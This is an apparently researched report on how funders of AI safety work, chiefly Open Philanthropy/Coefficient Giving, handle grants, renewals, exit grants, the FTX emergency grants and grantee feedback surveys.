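In October 2025, Berger reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds, and to a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy, case by case. By then more than 15 months had passed, longer than a small group could last on its savings. Officers also had more places to send projects Good Ventures wouldn't fund, because other donors' giving had more than doubled in a year, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

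### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, was the best-known AI-related grantee to lose support. Its grants had included $4.5 million over two years that it could spend on any of its work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*.

Lightcone Infrastructure's funding from Open Philanthropy ended in stages. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records a further $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploring new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Open Philanthropy had begun to narrow its support before Good Ventures announced its withdrawals. Only the farm animal team's guide describes exit grants as a regular practice, but Lightcone's grant shows that an AI-related grantee could get one too.

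By late 2024, Habryka was appealing to the public for money. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* put its needs for the next 12 months at about $3 million and its bank balance at around $200,000, less than a month's spending. He wrote that his past funders could largely no longer support Lightcone, for reasons that had little to do with its cost-effectiveness. According to a passage Pollock reproduces in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Good Ventures would not accept any future Open Philanthropy recommendation to fund Lightcone. Habryka believed that most of the Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong was well worth the money.

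If Habryka was right, persuading the program officer would have made no difference, because Lightcone needed to persuade a donor whom most grantees never speak to. Grantees normally put their effort into the relationship with their program officer, sending updates and taking calls. Habryka did argue with the donor, but on a public forum and after the decision.

Habryka also had an older complaint, that Open Philanthropy had declined to pay the running costs of his efforts to bring more donors into the field, including Lightspeed Grants, and had discouraged him from the work. He said he had worked on such efforts for years, but conceded that Open Philanthropy could reasonably have expected another donor to pay. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear this and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time the field had lost.

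Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about why Lightcone lost its funding. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, co-hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, Habryka argued that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He claimed that projects then had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode, and the hosts read out its written response instead. One listener, who admitted to knowing little of the background, thought Moskovitz had moral objections to views that Lightcone's community tolerated and was not mainly protecting his image.

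Habryka is not a neutral witness, since he has written that he considers the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures bad for the world. But Moskovitz confirmed an important part of Habryka's account, that the donor's personal convictions now limited what staff could fund.

Lightcone Infrastructure has continued to rely on public appeals, and *Our 2026 Fundraiser* had raised $1,457,155 of a $2 million goal at one count. An organisation with a large readership can raise money this way. Apart had about 3,500 past participants to turn to, and most small research groups have far fewer.

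### Grantees with little to complain about

Many grantees have had their support renewed without public argument. One example is the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which teaches engineering skills needed for AI safety research. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces funder records listing a grant of about $1.04 million in January 2025, after earlier support in July 2024. The second grant suggests that the funder remained confident in ARENA, though two grants six months apart also mean two rounds of questions in a year.

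Other grantees had funding for longer. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* records $737,000 over two years for research led by Atticus Geiger into how AI models work internally, and for course materials and a mentoring program. A two-year grant lets a researcher take on a project that will have no results after nine months, which is risky for someone who must reapply within a year.

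| Grantee | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research, January 2025 | $161,280 | Not stated | Monthly hackathons |
| Lightcone, before 2023 | $4.5 million | Two years | General support |
| Lightcone, 2023 | $2.96 million | Two years | LessWrong and new projects; $370,000 as an exit grant |
| ARENA, January 2025 | About $1.04 million | Not stated | Training program |
| Geiger's research group | $737,000 | Two years | Research, teaching and mentoring |
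| Resolution, 2026 | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | Not stated | Alignment research |

General support, which a grantee may spend as it thinks best, is especially valuable to organisations that do several things. Apart's leader reported that money for specific research projects was fairly easy to find, because many foundations and some companies provide it. He saw only three main sources of money for running an organisation that trains people: Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

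Public praise from grantees is mostly about money and speed. They have written much less about useful advice from program officers or light reporting requirements. Perhaps these benefits are real but too unremarkable for most grantees to post about.

### Resolution's conditional money

Resolution, formerly called Sequent, has the most favourable terms on public record. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation, much faster than the funder's estimate for complex grants. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results.

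This is a first grant, but its second part works partly like a renewal because Coefficient Giving has told Resolution in advance what more money will depend on. If Resolution hires the researchers it wants and can use the computing power, it has a strong claim to the $52 million. If hiring goes badly, it knows it still has about two-thirds of the total and can plan around that. Apart, by contrast, was trying to predict its funders' decisions from a trend line.

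Tying money to hiring could also do harm by giving a group a reason to hire quickly. CAIP's former employee blamed some of CAIP's trouble on hiring too fast. "Hiring success" could mean the number of people hired or how good they are, and Resolution has not published the exact test. If a program officer decides whether a group has met it, the conditional money may be nearly as uncertain as a renewal.

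Resolution's grant is also about a thousand times the size of Apart's January 2025 grant. Negotiating special terms is clearly worth the staff's time for a $160 million grant, but perhaps not for one of $160,000. A simple condition for a small grant need not take long to write, though. For example, an officer could add a paragraph to the grant letter promising Apart six more months at the same level if it ran five hackathons and at least 30 participants went on to further research.

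### Hiring, notice and candour

Uncertain renewal affects a group well before its money runs out. Suppose a research group receives a one-year grant and spends four months recruiting a research manager. When the manager starts, the group can promise only eight months' pay, compared with 20 under a two-year grant. Some good candidates with secure jobs will refuse, and others will ask for a higher salary to cover the risk.

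By the ninth month, the original staff begin to think about their own jobs. If the director applies for renewal three months before the grant ends and the investigation takes three months, the decision comes on the last day. Say each of the six has a 20 percent chance of taking another job during the wait. The chance that all six stay is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, so the group will probably lose somebody even if the funder renews the grant. If an earlier decision cut each person's chance of leaving to 5 percent, the chance of keeping everyone would rise to about 74 percent.

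These losses also make the next renewal harder. The program officer who investigates a year later will see a group that has lost its best engineer and finished its main project late. The officer may blame the director's management, though the funder's timing was partly the cause.

Notice periods make the director's choice harder. The group in the earlier example received its decision two weeks after the last safe date for giving notice. After Good Ventures' announcement, one forum reader pointed out that US law requires more warning for mass layoffs than for single dismissals, because many people are looking for similar work at once. He thought funders should likewise give more warning when they leave a whole area. For a single grantee, six months' warning, or an exit grant that covers those six months, would achieve much the same.

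Savings would help too, but most groups can't build them. Another commenter said funders mostly pay what the work costs, so a group with $200,000 of planned work gets about $200,000. That leaves nothing for a reserve or for fundraising that might bring in other donors. A group that did save might get a smaller grant next time, because a program officer would see that it needed less.

Renewal can also make grantees less honest with their funders. Suppose the director's lead researcher resigns a week before the six-monthly call. Telling the program officer could help, because the officer might know a replacement or agree to change the plan. But the calls influence renewal, and the director doesn't know how heavily a resignation would count. If she says nothing and hires someone within two months, the officer may never find out, but if she doesn't find anyone, she will have to explain both the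 vacancy and why she didn't mention it.

An exit grant would make it less risky for her to tell the truth, because at worst she would have a year to wind down instead of closing suddenly. Written conditions about the work would also help, since she could see whether the resignation mattered, but a condition about staffing would give her a definite reason to hide the resignation.

The funder's staff can also find it hard to be candid. Habryka told Moskovitz that Moskovitz's decisions had made people at Open Philanthropy more guarded. Moskovitz, who didn't work in its office, accepted that Habryka probably understood their feelings better than he did. He wrote that he had not intended this effect and would try to reduce it, and Habryka offered to message him examples as he noticed them. A program officer who doesn't feel free to argue for a grant or criticise the donor will struggle to tell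 a grantee frankly why its funding is ending.

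## Emergency grants after the collapse of FTX

For most of 2022, AI safety groups had another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, a charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to Fortune (2022), it started in February with plans to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and had awarded $160 million by 1 September. To make grants quickly, it gave more than 100 outside "regrantors" their own budgets, and within a few months they had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million.

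FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the fund's team announced its resignation the same day. Some grantees never received money the fund had promised them. Others feared a clawback, a demand from the bankruptcy estate to return payments made before the collapse. Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that some researchers were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. According to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*, Korbinian Kettnaker had to leave his PhD program at Cambridge when his FTX money fell through.

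The New York Times found that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. But $500 million of that went to Anthropic, so the other organisations shared a little over $30 million. Many of these were probably small groups with few other funders.

### The terms of the call

On 16 November, five days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy employee Bastian Stern published *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* on the EA Forum. The forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources* page, which collects offers of help, lists one that a group called Nonlinear made three days earlier.

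Applicants had to work on biosecurity, on risks from AI, or on building the part of the effective altruism movement concerned with the long-term future. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.) The call covered grantees who had not received all their money, grantees who had it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors and depositors, and anyone whose funding the collapse had disrupted in some other way, such as people expecting money from a Future Fund grantee who had planned to pass some on. A staff member confirmed that groups with enough money to keep operating for a long time could apply too.

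Open Philanthropy's *Application form for grantees impacted by recent events* asked for a CV, an account of what the applicant had already spent, and the dates by which they needed an answer and the money. It also asked what would happen if Open Philanthropy refused, including any financial hardship. Organisations applied once on behalf of all their staff, and applicants could attach whatever they had sent the Future Fund. One applicant commented that the form had instructions not to write new material and only two boxes for describing the grant, of 20 and 150 words, which staff later removed.

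The process showed some signs of haste. Another applicant found that many of his answers were missing from the emailed receipt. Staff replied that they had received the answers, and they fixed the error.

Open Philanthropy gave priority to urgent applications that seemed very likely to clear its bar for funding. If staff were unsure, they would try to answer by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if there was no urgency, but they might take longer because they were still deciding where the bar should be. Applicants with borderline projects who needed money soon therefore had the least certainty about when they would hear.

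A Future Fund grant did not guarantee a replacement from Open Philanthropy. Staff said they would apply the same standard as in their other long-term future programs, and that this standard was rising. They expected to refuse some applicants, possibly a sizeable fraction. But they promised to consider the benefits of stability and continuity, which gave existing projects some advantage over equally good new ones.

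The form did not accept new proposals. The call also excluded most global health and animal welfare work, though staff contacted a few such grantees themselves. Other donors could help if there was a serious chance they would give more than $250,000. Stern said they could contribute to the general effort, which would in effect replace some of Open Philanthropy's own spending, or ask to see particular kinds of applications, with the applicants' permission.

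### Grantees who wanted to give money back

Grantees who wanted to return their FTX money, out of guilt or fear of legal action, were a harder case for the funder. Suppose a researcher received $100,000 from the Future Fund, spent $60,000 and now wants to return the full amount. She needs $60,000 to replace what she spent and $40,000 to finish her work. Only the $40,000 would fund new research, so a funder that judges grants by their effect on the future has little reason to provide the other $60,000. Stern's post encouraged people in this position to apply, but warned them not to assume that they would get the money. Staff weren't even sure that the law would allow grantees to return their Future Fund grants.

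A reader suggested that Open Philanthropy offer a guarantee and pay only if a grantee lost money to a clawback. If the chance of that was one in ten, covering the researcher would cost an average of $10,000 instead of $100,000, and she could continue her work. A staff member replied that they didn't anticipate offering this "for various reasons", and later added that they were still working out some details.

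Another commenter gave a possible reason. If an uninsured philosophy student negligently broke his leg, he wrote, he probably wouldn't sue, because he could never collect the money. He would be much more likely to sue if he knew the student had insurance. A public guarantee would similarly have shown the bankruptcy estate that somebody rich was backing the grantees. If it tripled the risk to three in ten, the average cost would be $30,000, still well below $100,000, and the commenter agreed that insurance looked cheaper than replacing every grant. But all of that $30,000 would go to FTX's creditors, and Open Philanthropy would have made lawsuits against its own grantees more likely.

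### What applicants received

Ajeya Cotra, who handled applications from technical AI safety researchers, has given the best evidence on speed. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she recalled making 50 grants in about six weeks, though she had not led on a single grant in more than six years at Open Philanthropy before that. Most went to academics and some to AI safety non-profits, often for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, or for making models harder to trick. She said "hundreds and hundreds" of people had lost FTX money or were at risk of losing it, a figure that covers every field the Future Fund supported.

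Fifty grants in six weeks is more than eight a week. Even if Cotra worked 50 hours a week and spent no time on refusals, she would have had six hours for each grant, less than a third of the time a typical applicant now spends on an investigation. The figure of 50 is probably approximate, since she was recalling events from three years earlier and at first placed them in the wrong year. Even at half that rate, she would have decided on about four grants a week.

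Open Philanthropy recorded a total of $753,162 for individual Future Fund grantees who were changing careers. If the typical grant was between $15,000 and $30,000, which is a guess, the money helped about 25 to 50 people. It may have eased the loss of funding for researchers whose projects fell below the new bar. A forum reader had proposed something similar, three-month exit grants for projects that couldn't find another funder.

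Some of the money was meant to last well beyond the emergency. Open Philanthropy recommended $350,000 over three years to the University of Maryland for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise, meaning how they handle cases outside their training data. A three-year grant allows a professor to take on a PhD student, which would be hard with three months of emergency funding.

These two sums come to about $1.1 million, presumably a small part of the total, since Open Philanthropy listed its grants to organisations on separate pages. Cotra's estimate for all technical AI safety grants in 2022 doesn't separate out the emergency ones. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* lists the program among the year's highlights but gives no total. Five months after the call opened, a reader asked under Stern's post how many grants it had led to and what they totalled, but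 the thread has no reply.

Without the number of applications, the success rate is also unknown. Cotra's 50 grants could be most of what technical researchers asked for or a small part of it. She has described the emergency from a grantmaker's perspective, and the applicants' comments under the call are mostly about the form. An applicant refused after a ten-week wait would probably describe the program differently.

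### What Open Philanthropy put on hold

Open Philanthropy was able to move this quickly partly because it paused other work. In November, its co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky announced a pause on most new commitments in the areas it called "longtermist", which included AI. Staff kept their ordinary calls open but mostly stopped evaluating applications, except for urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet the funding standard, especially small ones. A researcher who had never received FTX money and applied that month with no pressing deadline might therefore have waited until the new year for a review.

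| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy; the Future Fund's team resigns |
| 16 November | Open Philanthropy invites affected grantees to apply |
| 28 December | Six weeks after the call opened |
| Around the end of December | The pause on most new commitments ends |
| Late January 2023 | Cotra returns to a more normal program |
| 30 January 2023 | Karnofsky announces publicly that the pause is over |

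Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that staff set the new bar by ranking nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from funders linked to FTX, and sorting them into tiers. They decided to fund anything at least as good as the fourth tier, and to fund the fifth tier under certain conditions, such as the grant not taking too long to investigate.

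About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's own recent grants in these areas, by value, would have reached at least the fourth tier, and about 70 percent at least the fifth. For the roughly 30 percent in the fifth tier, approval now depended partly on how much work the application made for staff. Someone with a simple request and a known track record could get funding when an equally promising but complicated project could not. The percentages don't include the Future Fund's grants, so they don't measure the emergency program's success rate.

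Existing grantees had to meet the higher bar too. Karnofsky expected to end funding for more of them than usual, though he said Open Philanthropy tried to give groups time to plan. Several readers wanted staff to tell each grantee its tier, and the heads of a few organisations, including Lightcone, offered to have theirs published. Another reader counted about 142 grants in the period and said that asking every grantee for permission to publish its tier would take a lot of senior staff time.

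The emergency took over Cotra's job for roughly ten weeks. She helped partly because the organisation needed more people. She told 80,000 Hours that some of those who had left the technical AI safety program had gone to work for the FTX Foundation.

She found the work interesting but unsatisfying, because she "just really couldn't dig into any particular thing very much". The projects seemed like reasonable bets to her, but nobody had spelled out how each piece of research would help prevent a catastrophe. She thought this had also been true of most of the funder's technical grants since 2015. By her account, those grants had usually depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety, so the emergency may have lowered the standard of investigation less than the speed of the grants suggests.

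After Cotra took over the technical program in late 2023, she decided fairly quickly on renewals and on requests from people who already knew the team, relying on signs such as a good track record. She investigated much more deeply in one area, tests of how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, where her call for proposals led to $25 million in grants. She conceded that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much across ten areas with less effort. Applicants who had no connections and worked in fields outside that call did not obviously benefit from either approach.

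### Fast grants since 2022

The grants that Coefficient Giving has publicised for their speed in 2025 and 2026, such as those to Jacob Tsimerman's institute and Resolution, went to new ventures. None was a bridging grant, meaning short-term money that keeps an existing group running until it finds longer-term funding. When CAIP and Apart Research were running out of money in 2025, both appealed to the public.

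One can reasonably argue for treating those groups differently from the Future Fund's grantees. In 2022, hundreds of people lost money on the same day through no fault of their own, and another funder had already vetted their projects. Open Philanthropy also got advice from the Future Fund's former staff. A group that runs short in an ordinary year may be short because several funders have reviewed its work and declined to fund it. A standing rescue program would also give groups a reason to hire before they had the money. Still, the short form and the question about the date by which money is needed would work just as well for a single group whose other funder unexpectedly withdrew.

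Smaller funds now cover some of this need. Manifund started in 2023, too late for the FTX emergency. Its regrantors decide independently, as the Future Fund's did, and a grant can take only days. According to a mid-2026 tally of funders, Manifund made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, an average of roughly $26,000. Coefficient Giving's 226 AI safety grants that year averaged about $1.8 million each. Apart's full appeal was equal to about 37 average Manifund grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which exists to fill urgent gaps, gave out about $10 million.

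The Future Fund was one of the fastest funders the field has had, but it left some approved grantees unpaid. On 6 December 2022, a forum user asked why the EA Infrastructure Fund, a small fund for effective altruism projects, seemed to have paused both new grants and payments on grants it had already approved.

Open Philanthropy could make emergency grants that winter because none of its money was in FTX, although Berger reported that its available assets lost almost half their value over 2022. It might be less able to help after a crash in AI shares if, as Chen suspects, it is exposed to them.

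## Surveys and grant records

Open Philanthropy occasionally surveys its grantees anonymously but does not appear to have published any of the results. No one appears to have surveyed AI safety applicants across the main funders. There is therefore no figure for the share of applicants who found the process slow, got a useful explanation or would apply again.

Open Philanthropy did publish a survey on another subject. In autumn 2020, it asked about 200 people what had led them towards work on the long-term future (Rose, *Introduction & Takeaways*). Staff mostly invited people they or their advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. Rose, who ran the survey, warned that it mainly captured "success stories" and included very little about people who had started on this path and then left. Rose also kept some results out of the public version, partly to protect respondents'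 privacy, and offered to discuss sharing more with people who needed them. Open Philanthropy could have handled its grantee survey in the same way.

By one EA Forum user's rough count, the user had privately messaged Open Philanthropy staff 42 times by April 2024, counting repeated messages on one subject once, and had received at least one reply in 22 cases (52 percent). Ten of the 23 staff members had never replied, though the user had contacted seven of those ten only once. The user thought the staff reasonably responsive. The messages came from one person and were not grant applications, so they are weak evidence about how staff treat applicants.

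### GiveWell's surveys

GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, has published two surveys of the kind that AI safety lacks. It is now a separate funder that works mainly on health in poor countries, so its scores can't stand in for Open Philanthropy's. GiveWell sent its first anonymous survey in July 2024 to people at 40 organisations that had been through one of its grant investigations since the start of 2022, and sent the same questions to people at 75 organisations in 2025 (GiveWell, 2025).

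| | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 55 | 122 |
| Replies | 32 (58%) | 80 (66%) |
| Replies after an investigation that led to a grant | 30 of 51 (59%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Replies after an investigation that did not | 2 of 4 (50%) | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Average satisfaction with the process, out of 5 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average satisfaction with its length, out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

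In 2025, people with a grant were more than three times as likely to reply as people without one. Contacts without a grant made up 18 percent of those invited (22 people) but only 6 percent of those who replied, so the average of 4.6 comes almost entirely from people GiveWell had funded.

GiveWell doesn't give separate averages for the two groups, but a hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the 75 grantees gave an average of 4.7 and the five others an average of 3.0. The average of all 80 replies would be (75 × 4.7 + 5 × 3.0) / 80, or 4.6, which matches the published figure. If all 122 people had replied and each group had kept its average, the overall average would have been (100 × 4.7 + 22 × 3.0) / 122, or 4.4. If the 17 contacts without a grant who didn't reply would have given an average of 2.0 instead, the overall average would have been about 4.3.

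That is still a good score, because most of GiveWell's invitations went to grantees. An open call for AI safety proposals probably produces many more refusals than grants. If a funder accepted 100 applicants and refused 900, with the same averages of 4.7 and 3.0, the average for all 1,000 would be 3.2, but a survey of only the grantees would show 4.7.

The rise in GiveWell's score from 4.2 to 4.6 is harder to dismiss. It did not come from hearing less from people without a grant, who made up one in 16 replies in both years. But 32 replies is a small number, and the two surveys covered different investigations.

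The written comments may be more useful to an AI safety funder than the averages. In 2024, 13 of the 32 respondents commented on the expectations GiveWell had set about timing. Three were positive, but most of the 13 wanted clearer information about when GiveWell would decide. GiveWell concluded that people minded long investigations less than poor communication about them. JJ Hepburn made a similar argument about AI safety funders. Some respondents had also struggled when their main contact at GiveWell changed, or wanted to know their chances of funding during the investigation.

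GiveWell said it would ask about applicants' deadlines early and would sometimes provide short-term funding to keep a program running until it could decide on a larger grant. Both steps would help a director who has to give her staff notice by a certain date. Satisfaction with the length of investigations was higher a year later, though GiveWell still called it a relative weak point.

### Comparison with other funders

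A score of 4.6 is hard to interpret without other funders' scores, because grantees tend to be polite about people who give them money.

The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), a US non-profit, tries to solve this with its Grantee Perception Report. A foundation commissions the report, and CEP surveys the foundation's grantees and combines their answers so that the foundation can't tell who wrote what. CEP then compares the results with those of similar funders and with the foundation's own past results, according to the Packard Foundation's *2025 Grantee Perception Report*. CEP has produced these reports for over 300 foundations, according to *Listening to lead* (2025), in which the climate funder ClimateWorks discusses its own report.

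Comparisons with other funders can be uncomfortable. *Memo of Key Findings and Recommendations* (2022), which the Center for Effective Philanthropy wrote for the Trump Foundation in Israel, ranked the foundation in the top 40 percent of funders for its effect on public policy. But grantees and other partners rated its overall impact on their fields lower than other funders' grantees rated theirs, and this rating had fallen since 2020. Some foundations publicly admit to poor results, as the Ford Foundation did in *Closing the feedback loop*, which acknowledges that four surveys between 2008 and 2017 consistently found it had "much to improve".

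Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that their survey roughly followed the Grantee Perception Report, but they ran it themselves. Grantees therefore had to trust the funder to protect their anonymity, and the survey provided no results from peer funders for comparison.

Coefficient Giving would probably need separate results for its AI teams. Scores at the Hewlett Foundation varied between programs, according to its *Grantee Perceptions*. Coefficient Giving works on about a dozen causes, so good scores in malaria, farm animals and housing could hide bad ones in AI governance. But the smaller the group, the easier it is to guess who wrote a comment. A program officer who reads that someone lost an engineer while waiting for a renewal in March may quickly work out which grantee it was. A commenter on the EA Forum who used to work for a funder made much the same point, and thought even anonymous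 surveys miss what grantees really think.

Few funders survey the applicants they decline, but the Paul Hamlyn Foundation, a British charity, does. For its *Listening and learning*, CEP surveyed both grant holders and declined applicants in autumn 2025. A similar survey would be the most useful one to run in AI safety, because it would reach the declined applicants whom Open Philanthropy's grantee survey misses.

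### Counting complaints

Without a survey, an outsider can't tell from public complaints how many of a funder's applicants are dissatisfied, because the number of complaints also depends on what share of the dissatisfied ones post. Suppose that 1,000 people apply in a year and 12 of them post complaints. Those 12 could be 20 percent of 60 dissatisfied applicants or 2 percent of 600, so the share of applicants who are dissatisfied could be 6 percent or 60 percent.

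Fear also affects who complains. Suppose 300 applicants are dissatisfied, and 200 of them hope to apply again. If only 1 percent of those 200 post, there are two complaints from that group. The other 100 have left the field or found money elsewhere, and if 10 percent of them post, they add ten more. The total is again 12, but ten of the complaints come from the third of dissatisfied applicants who no longer need the funder. Readers would learn a lot about why people leave but very little about what current grantees put up with.

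Gratitude biases answers more subtly than fear does. A fearful grantee knows what went wrong but keeps quiet, while a grateful one may sincerely think a four-month wait was acceptable in return for two years of salary. Anonymity therefore does little to reduce this bias, and GiveWell's average probably reflects some of it. Anger has the opposite effect, since rejected applicants may blame the process for a correct decision. Nobody knows which of these effects is largest among Open Philanthropy's applicants, so there is no sound way to correct for them.

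Fear can also make the public record less accurate. In a complaint on the EA Forum, a user said they had heard that Open Philanthropy promised an AI safety project money, then cut the grant by exactly the amount that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had since offered. The user didn't name the project, to avoid hurting its chances of future funding, and posted the story without checking it with Open Philanthropy.

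The user had the order of events wrong. Somebody involved, who also asked to stay anonymous, explained that the project had received $200,000 through the other fund while it was still in discussions with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the lower of two budgets, minus the $200,000. The user apologised and accepted that Open Philanthropy had broken no promise, though the person involved still thought the arrangement was unfair to the other fund. An Open Philanthropy employee had replied that he couldn't identify the project and asked for details.

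In the same discussion, the researcher Neel Nanda wrote that Open Philanthropy once reduced a grant to him because another funder had covered part of the cost, and that he found this "extremely reasonable". He probably wouldn't have mentioned it if someone else hadn't complained.

### What grant records show

Open Philanthropy's old database listed the title, recipient, focus area, amount and date of each grant, so these records don't depend on anyone's willingness to post. For example, one entry lists $209,765 for the operating costs of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. The records are good evidence of who received money and how much, and they can correct mistakes, such as the belief that Open Philanthropy had once funded CAIP and then dropped it.

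Searching the grant records takes some care. Open Philanthropy filed the Cambridge grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", along with $2.3 million for AI fellowships run by a group called ERA. A search only under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" would have missed both.

The grant databases are incomplete. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* states that Coefficient Giving's databases include the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months, and that staff sometimes wait for the grantee's own announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gives three reasons for leaving a grant out: danger to the grantee, a request for privacy, and contentious political work whose opponents could use the information. Grants to AI policy groups are therefore probably more likely to be missing than grants to interpretability researchers.

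Since 2023 the funder has also left most individuals' names off its grant pages, so outsiders usually can't see whether it funded the same researcher twice. It lists some similar grants together as one entry, so the 226 public AI grants Manifund counted for 2025 may represent a larger number of smaller grants. Manifund didn't know the total value of the unpublished grants.

The records also lack the information applicants most want. They omit application dates and refusals, so nobody can calculate decision times or success rates from them. For many years, Open Philanthropy's communications staff wrote a short page for most grants, in which they tried to explain why the grant was made. Open Philanthropy stopped producing these pages in mid-2025, so the reasons for approvals are now harder to find too.

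Open Philanthropy's grants database doesn't always show why a group's entries stop. If a research group has entries for $300,000 in January 2023 and $300,000 in January 2024, and nothing after that, Open Philanthropy may have refused a renewal, or the group may have found another donor, closed, asked for privacy or decided not to apply. The database would look the same in each case, except that staff sometimes label a final payment as an exit grant in its title.

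Some databases combine the records of several funders. *Announcing Trace* describes Manifund's database, which covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders, going back to 2003. Where funders don't report a figure, it includes rough estimates, marked as such. Combining records makes it easier to see who else supports a group, but it doesn't show which applications funders refused. Copying records can also introduce errors. A reader of *EA Grants Database*, which announced a similar site, found that the site showed no recent Coefficient Giving grants, although the funder's own site listed them. The site's maker then fixed the problem.

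### Statistics on refusals

Coefficient Giving presumably already holds most of the missing information, because it receives and decides on every application. It could publish the number of applications, the share it approved and the median wait at each stage without surveying anyone. Those figures would include the people who gave up and the people who are afraid to complain.

David Kristoffersson, who has applied for AI safety funding, suggested on the EA Forum that funders publish the percentage of applications they refuse for each reason. For example, a funder might report that 30 percent of applications did not pursue its AI safety objectives and that it would have funded another 20 percent with more money. He suggested that applicants could perhaps also email a request for some of their own scores and get an automatic reply.

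The two percentages would be useful in different ways. Suppose 200 people apply to a call and staff fund 30. If 60 of the others were off topic and 40 were good enough to fund but didn't fit the budget, a donor would know of 40 more projects worth looking at. An applicant without a score would know only that refusals were quite often about money. The figures would be only as reliable as the reasons staff chose to record.

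*We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a plan by the team behind a public database of AI safety projects to give away $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Every application, review and decision would be public, so outsiders could calculate a success rate and read the reasons for each refusal. But some people may not apply if other funders can see that they were turned down, and they would be as hard to count as the Open Philanthropy applicants who have stayed silent.
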